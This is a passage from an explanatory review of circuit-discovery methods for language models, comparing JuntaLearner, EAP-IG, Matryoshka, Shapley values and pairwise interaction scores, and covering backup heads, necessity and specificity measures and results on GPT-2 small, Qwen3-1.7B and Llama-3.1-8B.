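The backups probably explain only part of the increase for the name movers. The negative name movers are also downstream of 9.6 and 9.9. Pinning them keeps their copy suppression at full strength, which makes removing the name movers more harmful.

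### How JuntaLearner searches for sets

Testing every set is impossible, and sampling enough random sets for every component would be slow in a large model. The researchers' method, JuntaLearner, therefore learns which sets are worth testing. Each component has an inclusion score, which starts at 0. At each step, the method does the following:

1. Add random noise to the inclusion scores and select the $k$ components with the highest totals. Repeat this to get several sets.
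2. Patch each set as a whole on the same prompt pairs and measure its effect. Some runs also pin half or all of the later components as witnesses.
3. Use gradients to raise the inclusion scores of components that make the sets' effects larger.

The set size $k$ shrinks during training, going from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several components are missing, and smaller sets help identify which components are responsible. The final ranking is based on the sum of each component's gradients over the whole run, after rescaling them and limiting the influence of any single step.

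This can find a dormant backup without any witnesses. Let $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$, each between 0 and 1, be the degrees to which the two components are patched. In examples A and B, the effect is $\beta_a\beta_b$. The gradient for either component is the degree to which the other is patched, so each gets credit whenever the other is in the set. A gradient taken in the intact model, where $\beta_a = \beta_b = 0$, gives neither any credit.

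In the last stage of the schedule, where $k$ is 1, patching either substitute alone has no effect, so all of their credit comes from the larger sets tested earlier. The schedule for Llama-3.1-8B goes from sets of 142 heads down to sets of 7 and never tests single heads.

### Measuring necessity and specificity

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues argue that a good circuit should also be necessary and specific to its task. Let $C_\ell$ be the top $\ell$ components in a ranking. They measure necessity by a score they call "kill", the damage from patching the circuit as a share of the damage from patching every candidate:

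$$\text{kill}(\ell) = \frac{E(C_\ell)}{E(\text{all candidates})}.$$

In examples A and B, a circuit with only one of the substitutes has a kill score of 0, and a circuit with both has a score of 1. Unlike faithfulness, the kill score therefore penalises a ranking that leaves out a backup.

Removing general-purpose components also causes a lot of damage. To account for this, the "net" score subtracts the average damage to the other tasks, $\mathcal{T}$:

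$$\text{net}(\ell) = \min\{1, \text{kill}(\ell)\} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max\{0, \text{kill}_j(\ell)\}.$$

If patching an IOI circuit removes 80% of the model's performance on IOI and an average of 30% on the other tasks, the net score is 0.5.

They summarise each measure by averaging over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. They also cap every value at 1, so a circuit that outperforms the model gets no extra credit, but it isn't penalised for the difference as it would be under CMD.

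### Results on three models

The tests covered the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, addition, repeating a sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. All methods except Matryoshka and JuntaLearner ranked heads by their signed scores.

| Method | Necessity (kill) | Faithfulness | Specificity (net) | Worst specificity |
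|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact single patching | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

JuntaLearner clearly beat EAP-IG, but with default settings it led exact single patching by at most 0.01 on average on each of the three measures. JuntaLearner's worst specificity score was better, at 0.21 compared with 0.12. The tuned version did better partly because the researchers chose its settings separately for each task and measure, from 24 to 76 configurations per combination of model and task. Ranking by signed scores instead of absolute ones made a larger difference, raising exact single patching's necessity score from 0.56 to 0.64.

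The averages hide some differences between models. On GPT-2 small, exact patching, EAP and JuntaLearner's default scored within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every test. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner beat every other method on all three measures when the tasks were pooled. Its slowest training run there took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

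On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG's circuits were among the most necessary on four of the five tasks but had negative specificity on three. The same heads ranked near the top for several tasks, so removing them also hurt performance on the other tasks.

#### Did sets and witnesses help?

None of the default configurations pinned any witnesses, so JuntaLearner's default scores in the table reflect training on sets but not pinning, the idea taken from the rock throwers. Pinning all the later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it lowered necessity and faithfulness, but the configurations with the best specificity on each task pinned witnesses, and the tuned specificity scores include those configurations.

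One likely reason is that pinning every later head blocks useful routes as well as backups. For example, the S-inhibition heads would lose credit for redirecting the name movers' attention if the name movers were pinned.

The researchers regard their results from shrinking the set size during training as the clearest evidence that sets matter. They used a statistical model of all their runs to compare this schedule with training on single components throughout. The shrinking schedule did better on every measure in every model tested, but each difference was less than one standard deviation of the statistical model's uncertainty, so this is only weak evidence.

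#### Comparison with Matryoshka

Each method does best on the measures that match its training. JuntaLearner's default beat Matryoshka on necessity in 12 of the 15 combinations and on specificity in 13, but Matryoshka scored better on faithfulness in 8.

On MIB, Matryoshka had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model, but also because its faithfulness rose slightly faster at small circuit sizes. Outperforming the full model is a disadvantage under CMD, where the average over the 12 combinations was about 0.92 for Matryoshka and 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

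### What a ranking leaves out

Both methods learn from sets but still return a single ranking of components, which limits what even a perfect search can find. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are substitutes and $c$ is an independent component that contributes 0.4, so the output is $a + b - ab + 0.4c$. The most damaging single component to remove is $c$, with an effect of 0.4, but the most damaging pair is $a$ and $b$, with an effect of 1. A ranking that starts with $c$ cannot have $a$ and $b$ as its top two, so no ranking can identify both the most damaging component and the most damaging pair.

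A ranking also cannot show which components substitute for each other. Suppose four components, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, form two pairs of substitutes, and each pair supplies half of the output. All four are equally important and should get the same score, whether $a$ is paired with $b$ or with $c$. But removing $a$ and $b$ together halves the output if they are a pair and has no effect if $a$ is paired with $c$.

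#### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, turns the effects of removing sets of components into a score for each component. The researcher removes the components one at a time, records how much each removal lowers the output, and averages over every possible order. In example A, whichever component is removed second causes the whole loss of 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. The same is true in example B, so the dormant backup gets credit that EAP-IG does not give it.

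In terms of interactions, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|},$$

where the sum covers every set $T$ that contains $i$. Each interaction is divided equally among its members, and the values add up to the effect of removing everything. But as with EAP-IG, two independent components that share the output equally also get 1/2 each, and so do two that are both needed. The average preserves the total and loses the relationship.

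### Scores for pairs

Scoring pairs could recover some of this information. Computing the exact interaction between every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 joint patches for each prompt pair, in addition to the single-head patches. Gong and colleagues measured these interactions for the documented heads of the IOI circuit and found strong ones between the name movers and their backups. They plotted only the size of each interaction, not its sign, so the plot does not show which pairs are substitutes.

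The sign of an interaction also does not establish whether two components substitute for each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions between all four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but these heads do not replace one another. Removing an S-inhibition head makes the negative name movers less harmful, which is closer to erasure than to substitution. Removing head 8.6 alone halves the effects of 10.7 (from −1.25 to −0.62) and 11.10 (from −0.83 to −0.41).

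#### Connection is not interaction

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that produces pairwise scores with much less computation. UNPACK runs the model once and holds its attention weights and neuron activations at the values from that run. This makes the rest of the model nearly linear, so UNPACK can split each component's input into contributions from earlier components. For an attention head, the score measures how much an earlier component's contribution varies between the positions the head could attend to. For an MLP, it measures the size of the earlier component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

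The scores predict how much performance drops when these connections are cut, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 among components in the same layer in five Pythia models. On IOI, an S-inhibition head was the strongest input to the name movers' queries, as expected from path patching.

These scores measure how strongly one component feeds another, not whether the two components' effects add, although Chen, Plaat and van Stein call them "interaction scores". In example A, neither substitute feeds the other, so their score would be 0 even though their interaction is +1. In a chain, one component feeds the next strongly, but their interaction is −1.

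Strong contributions may also be unnecessary for a task. UNPACK gave first-layer components high scores on IOI prompts, and the scores stayed high when the repeated name was absent. The scores are therefore most useful for choosing which connections to test.

#### Redundancy and synergy in the same pair

Even an exact interaction can mislead if it is averaged over different states of the model. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three components are present, and 0 otherwise. With all three present, removing any one leaves the output at 1 and removing two changes it to 0, so $a$ and $b$ have an interaction of +1. Once $c$ is removed, $a$ and $b$ are both needed and their interaction is −1. The average is 0, so $a$ and $b$ would wrongly appear independent.

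In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason that one signed number per pair cannot describe both redundancy and synergy, their term for components that achieve more together than separately. Their proof uses three random bits and an output that is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Knowing any two bits doesn't help predict the output unless the third is also known. Some standard pairwise scores are therefore 0, while others spread the three-way interaction over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4.

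The proof covers only this example, as Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not show that signed scores always fail. Their remedy is still useful because its three scores distinguish cases that have identical Shapley values. They ablate a group of components, then measure the gain from restoring one of them with every combination of the others restored, including none. The smallest gain is the component's unique contribution. Its redundancy is the gain from restoring it alone minus the smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from restoring it alone.

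| Relation between $a$ and $b$ | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (A or B) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent, $y = (a+b)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed, $y = ab$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For each pair, they report the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy found in any combination of the other components. In the example with three components, $a$ and $b$ would score 1 on both.

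Aghilar and colleagues tested this on all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in the IOI circuit. Induction and S-inhibition heads had high synergy (0.383) and almost no redundancy (0.003), as expected if one type feeds the other. Duplicate-token and induction heads were redundant (0.226) and had no synergy, which also makes sense because both signal that a name has been repeated.

Their summary describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but the averages do not support this. Pairs of name movers had more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), and so did pairs of S-inhibition heads. The ten heads include none of the eight documented backups, so the experiment does not test the best-known case of substitution. Adding the rest of the 26-head circuit would raise the number of combinations to about 67 million.

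### Choosing edges from given scores

Most discovery methods still give each edge one score, so the researcher has to decide which edges to keep. In an entry to the *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only this step. They tried three ideas:

- **Resampling:** compute the scores on ten random resamples of the prompts and discard edges whose sign is uncertain. About 9% of edges changed sign between samples on IOI in GPT-2 small.
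- **A minimum share of positive edges:** fill part of the circuit with the highest positive scores before choosing the rest by absolute size. This prevents edges that work against the right answer from taking up too much of a small circuit.
- **Integer programming:** find the connected circuit with the highest possible total score for its size, instead of adding edges greedily.

The gains were small. Integer programming with a minimum share of positive edges improved CMD in four of six combinations of model and task, for example from 0.031 to 0.029 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Integer programming with resampling improved CPR in four of six combinations. Resampling sometimes made CMD much worse, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 on the validation prompts for IOI in Qwen-2.5.

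Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues conclude that the scores do not match the true importance of the edges. Adding the scores may be part of the problem. If two substitutes each score 1/2, the program scores the pair at 1 and either one alone at 1/2, although either is enough for a faithful circuit. It can therefore include the second substitute in place of an edge that the circuit needs elsewhere. Better estimates of individual effects would not fix this, because the program would still add them up.

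### Several circuits for one mechanism

When a faithful circuit needs only one sender of each OR gate, several circuits are equally good. Ten independent OR gates with two senders each would allow 1,024 minimal circuits. Earlier researchers listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found many that made no errors. The number of these circuits grew quickly with network size.

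The 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia models suggest that this also happens in language models. They ran the same copying task with tokens ranging from rare to common. Edges found only with one frequency range also helped with the others, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. A core of edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

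To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. In these models, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure. Weak tests are therefore unlikely to explain the result for token frequency, although they could still have missed very small differences.

Some evaluations also make differences between circuits easy to miss because they keep all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that keeping them all raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The extra connections may include substitutes that the search removed.

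They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes accidental choices, but it can also remove substitutes. If each run keeps one of three interchangeable edges at random, each edge appears in about a third of the runs, and a majority rule discards all three. The edges kept by this rule worked well on the copying task, so it did not remove any essential group there. To look for substitutes, a researcher could instead take the edges that appear in only some runs and test whether removing them together does more harm than removing them one at a time.
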